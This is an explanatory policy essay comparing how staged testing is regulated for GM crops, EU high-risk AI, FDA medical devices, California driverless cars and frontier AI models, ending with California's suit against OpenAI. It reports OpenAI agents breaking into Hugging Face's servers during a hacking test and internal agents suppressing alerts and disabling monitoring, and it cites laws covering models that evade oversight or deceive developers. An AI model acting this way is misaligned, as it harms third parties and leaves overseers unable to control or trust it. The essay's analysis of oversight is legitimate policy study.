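In 2001 the European Union adopted Directive 2001/18/EC on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), such as maize with an added gene that protects it from insects. Under the directive's step-by-step principle, a developer may gradually loosen containment and enlarge a release, but only if its evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one will be safe for health and the environment. According to the directive's preamble, most new GMO products need some release at the research stage, and no GMO may be marketed before satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems its use could affect.

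A new variety of maize might move from a laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small plot far from other maize, then to larger fields. Before a field trial, the developer sends a national authority an assessment of its environmental risks. The authority normally has 90 days to answer, and the developer must wait for its written consent. The public can comment, but neighbours cannot veto the trial. If a new risk emerges, the authority can change the conditions or stop the trial. Permission to sell the crop must be renewed within ten years.

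OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 followed a similar sequence, but the company decided for itself whether the evidence from one stage justified the next. The maize also stays much the same between steps, and a developer that inserts a different gene has a new organism to assess. If the principle were applied to a self-generating learning system, each new learning rule would have to go back to the laboratory unless the developer could show that the earlier results still held.

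### The AI Act's exemption for research

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which has two exemptions for research. One covers AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

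Ordinary AI products remain subject to the Act even when scientists use them for research, according to its preamble as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A general coding agent would therefore not be exempt just because it helps build the next model.

The Act does not give a general definition of real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a hospital that runs a diagnostic AI on live patient data without showing anyone the results. This may count as real-world testing because the hospital is testing the AI for its intended purpose, even though the test is very well contained and changes no patient's treatment. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified for the research exemption if OpenAI had run it in the EU, because it took place in a sandbox and the model was never meant for sale. The exemption depends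 on a test's purpose and setting, which are a poor guide to how much harm the system could do if containment failed.

The Act may also cover some internal deployment. It defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the developer's own use in the EU. A company that used its own AI system there for ordinary office work could therefore be covered, while one that used it only for research might not be. Agents that build the next model are hard to classify, because their work is both research and a normal part of the business.

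### Live tests under the AI Act

A company that wants to test a high-risk AI system on people in the EU has two options, one of which is to join a regulatory sandbox. This is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox working.

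The company can also run a live test outside a sandbox, under Article 60. Lawmakers added this option to speed up development, according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, but attached safeguards because of the possible effects on people. activeMind.legal's *Article 60* lists the main conditions:

- The company submits a test plan to the national authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer.
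- The company registers the test in an EU database, parts of which are closed to the public for areas such as policing and migration.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and the company protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
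- Participants can leave at any time, without giving a reason, and ask the company to delete their data.

The authority can inspect the test without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and immediately act to reduce the harm, or suspend the test until it has done so. The company is also liable under existing law for any damage.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand. activeMind.legal's *Article 61* requires the company to explain the test's nature, aims and expected duration in clear terms. Facebook's emotion experiment would have failed this requirement. (There is an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.)

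These conditions emphasize containment more than statistical control. The plan must describe the test's objectives and methods, but Article 60 does not require a comparison group. The reversibility condition is easier to meet for software that ranks job applicants, since an employer can discard the ranking and start again. It would be much harder to meet for an AI that gives people personal advice, because withdrawing the advice does not undo a decision to leave a job. The time limit protects participants from an endless trial, but it also prevents a company from studying harms that take longer to appear.

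Approval by silence is the weakest condition. It protects companies from slow officials, but it also lets a test begin before any official has read the plan. Under the GMO directive, by contrast, an authority's silence does not count as permission.

### Which systems the EU rules leave out, and when they apply

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and since July also AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. For cars, aircraft and some other products, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow live tests under its own framework. These frameworks must keep most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but not the one on reversibility, presumably because a car's turn into traffic cannot be undone.

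Most recommendation systems, pricing programs and general chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. YouTube and Kuaishou would therefore not need approval under Article 60 to let AI agents run A/B tests on European viewers, and two petrol stations would not need it to install pricing software. Article 60 also applies only to tests before a system's launch, so it would be poorly suited to a product that changes every week, even if the product were high-risk. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms such as YouTube to assess risks before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact, but does not require permission for each test.

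The July amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They did not postpone Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026. For now, the AI Act gives a company little reason to apply for a supervised test of its hiring software, because the company can launch the software without the assessment that the test would help it prepare for. The amendments also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much force Article 60 has in the meantime.

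A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance deadline is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If an exempt system rewrote its own learning rule in 2028, its developer would have to decide whether the change was significant enough to end the exemption.

### What happens in the EU when a system changes

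Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring proof of safety before release. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the developer does the assessment itself and needs no outside approval.

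A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

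This suits online learning with a fixed rule better than a system that writes new rules, because the developer cannot describe those rules in advance. An unplanned rewrite that leaves the system compliant would not be a substantial modification, but to find out whether the new version complies, the developer would in practice have to repeat much of the assessment before knowing whether the law required a new assessment.

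### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to approve changes in advance. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

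The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the results a new version must achieve and how users will learn about the update. The assessment also has to consider how the changes might affect one another. Such a requirement might have helped OpenAI before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined changes that had looked beneficial separately.

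Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults. Its plan allows it to retrain the model twice a year on images from more hospitals, using the same learning rule. Each new version must be tested on X-rays it has never been given, 400 with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without. A version passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 90% for the share of collapsed lungs it finds and above 87% for the share of other patients it correctly clears.

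| | Spring update | Autumn update |
|---|---|---|
| Change | New images, same learning rule | An AI agent rewrites the loss |
| Collapsed lungs found | 380 of 400 (95%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Lower end of the interval | About 93% | About 95% |
| Other patients cleared | 910 of 1,000 (91%) | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| Lower end of the interval | About 89% | About 90% |
| Permitted under the plan? | Yes | No |

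The company can release the spring update without applying again. The autumn update scores better on both measures, but the plan covers new images and does not cover a new loss function, so the company would have to go back to the FDA before releasing a change this important.

A good test score does not show how a model achieved it. Researchers have found X-ray models that detect collapsed lungs partly by spotting the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model can score well and still miss undiagnosed patients. Training on new images can also cause this problem, but with a familiar learning rule the manufacturer and the FDA know which faults to look for. A new learning rule may require different tests.

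A plan can include updates that software makes automatically. But the FDA asks for specific changes that it can review, so it would probably not accept a plan that allowed any learning rule whose results passed the test. The company could still submit a frozen model trained with a rule its agent had found.

These plans govern changes to a device that is already authorised. If an unauthorised device poses a significant risk, a company generally needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board, and the patients' informed consent, before testing it on patients. Much as in the EU, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, but the ethics board must explicitly approve it.

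### Driverless cars in California

Pedestrians cannot refuse to share a road with a driverless car the way patients can refuse to join a device trial, so California relies on permits. Under the rules in force in 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decided separately whether a company could carry passengers and charge them.

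The requirements increased at each stage. For the first permit, a company needed trained drivers and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. To remove the driver, it also needed a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police, and it had to certify that the car could operate safely without anyone inside. For deployment, it had to give the DMV a summary of its test results. Much of the evidence came from the company, and the DMV did not run its own driving test.

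Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reached the last stage. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors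 that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

The suspension still let Cruise test with safety drivers, which in effect returned it to the first stage. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and didn't have to win a lawsuit first. But the permits depended on information from the company, and the DMV could have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging from the start.

No permit stage could have proved that the cars were as safe as human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company whose cars had driven five million miles without a death could rule out only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles. The DMV needed other evidence, such as data on less serious crashes, and the power to act on a single revealing case. The dragging was revealing because the car had followed its normal procedure after a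 collision without recognising that a person was underneath.

California's rules were also looser about changes than the FDA's. A company needed approval to drive in new places or conditions, but generally not for each software update, so a car's software could change greatly under the same permit.

| | EU crop trial | EU test of high-risk AI | US medical device | Driverless car in California, 2023 |
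|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | National authority, in writing | National authority, or its silence | FDA, and an ethics board for a trial | Two state agencies |
| What to show first | Environmental risks, using earlier steps | A test plan and safeguards | Earlier evidence and a trial plan | Tests, and the company's own certification |
| Who consents | Nobody individually | Each participant, with an exception for policing | Each patient, with few exceptions | Passengers, by choosing to ride |
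| How long | As the authority allows | Six months, plus six | As the trial plan allows | Renewable test permits, no fixed limit on deployment |
| Who can stop it | The authority | The authority or the company | The FDA, the ethics board or the company | Either agency, for its own permits |
| When it changes | The authority reviews new risks | After release, a new assessment unless planned | After release, a new review unless planned | Approval for new places, not most updates |

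### What general-purpose AI faces

Developers of general-purpose models need none of these approvals unless they build the model into a regulated product. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk" or the developer learns that it will, so notification can come before release. The Act presumes that a model meets these criteria when its training uses more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but can release it without the Commission's approval.

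In the United States, the main laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

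None of these laws requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. New York's legislature came closest in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition. The state can penalise a developer for not following the precautions it publicly commits to in its framework, but the developer chooses most of them.

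SB 53 covers internal use more directly than many safety rules do. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks. The duty to report incidents is narrower, mainly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported.

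The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The Accord could therefore reach internal deployment sooner than the Illinois audits will. But companies can leave the Accord, and auditors who depend on them for fees have a reason to be lenient.

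### California's suit against OpenAI

When no regulator has to approve a test, the courts may have to decide afterwards whether it was acceptable. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

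The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. In California law, a public nuisance is roughly something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that the company tested experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

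Cities and counties in California sued companies that promoted lead paint under public nuisance law, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Lead paint was in many homes, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into one company's servers and a few accounts elsewhere, so California will probably have to persuade the court that the danger to everyone else was serious enough. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", which may help show that the danger was not limited to a single test.

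The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June give this claim some support. OpenAI could answer that agents breaking rules inside a test did not make an attack on another company predictable, but that answer is weaker for a test of hacking skill than for most other tests. OpenAI said publicly that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If every laboratory knew of the problem, though, that would also suggest that the risk was foreseeable. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

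Taking away profits is an uncertain remedy for a failed experiment. OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible, so it may be hard to identify any profit from the test. An order to improve containment would do more to protect the public, but a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment without detailed standards like the FDA's for medical devices.

The suit could also discourage disclosure, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. States could reduce this effect by requiring every developer to report containment failures, including those that injure no one.
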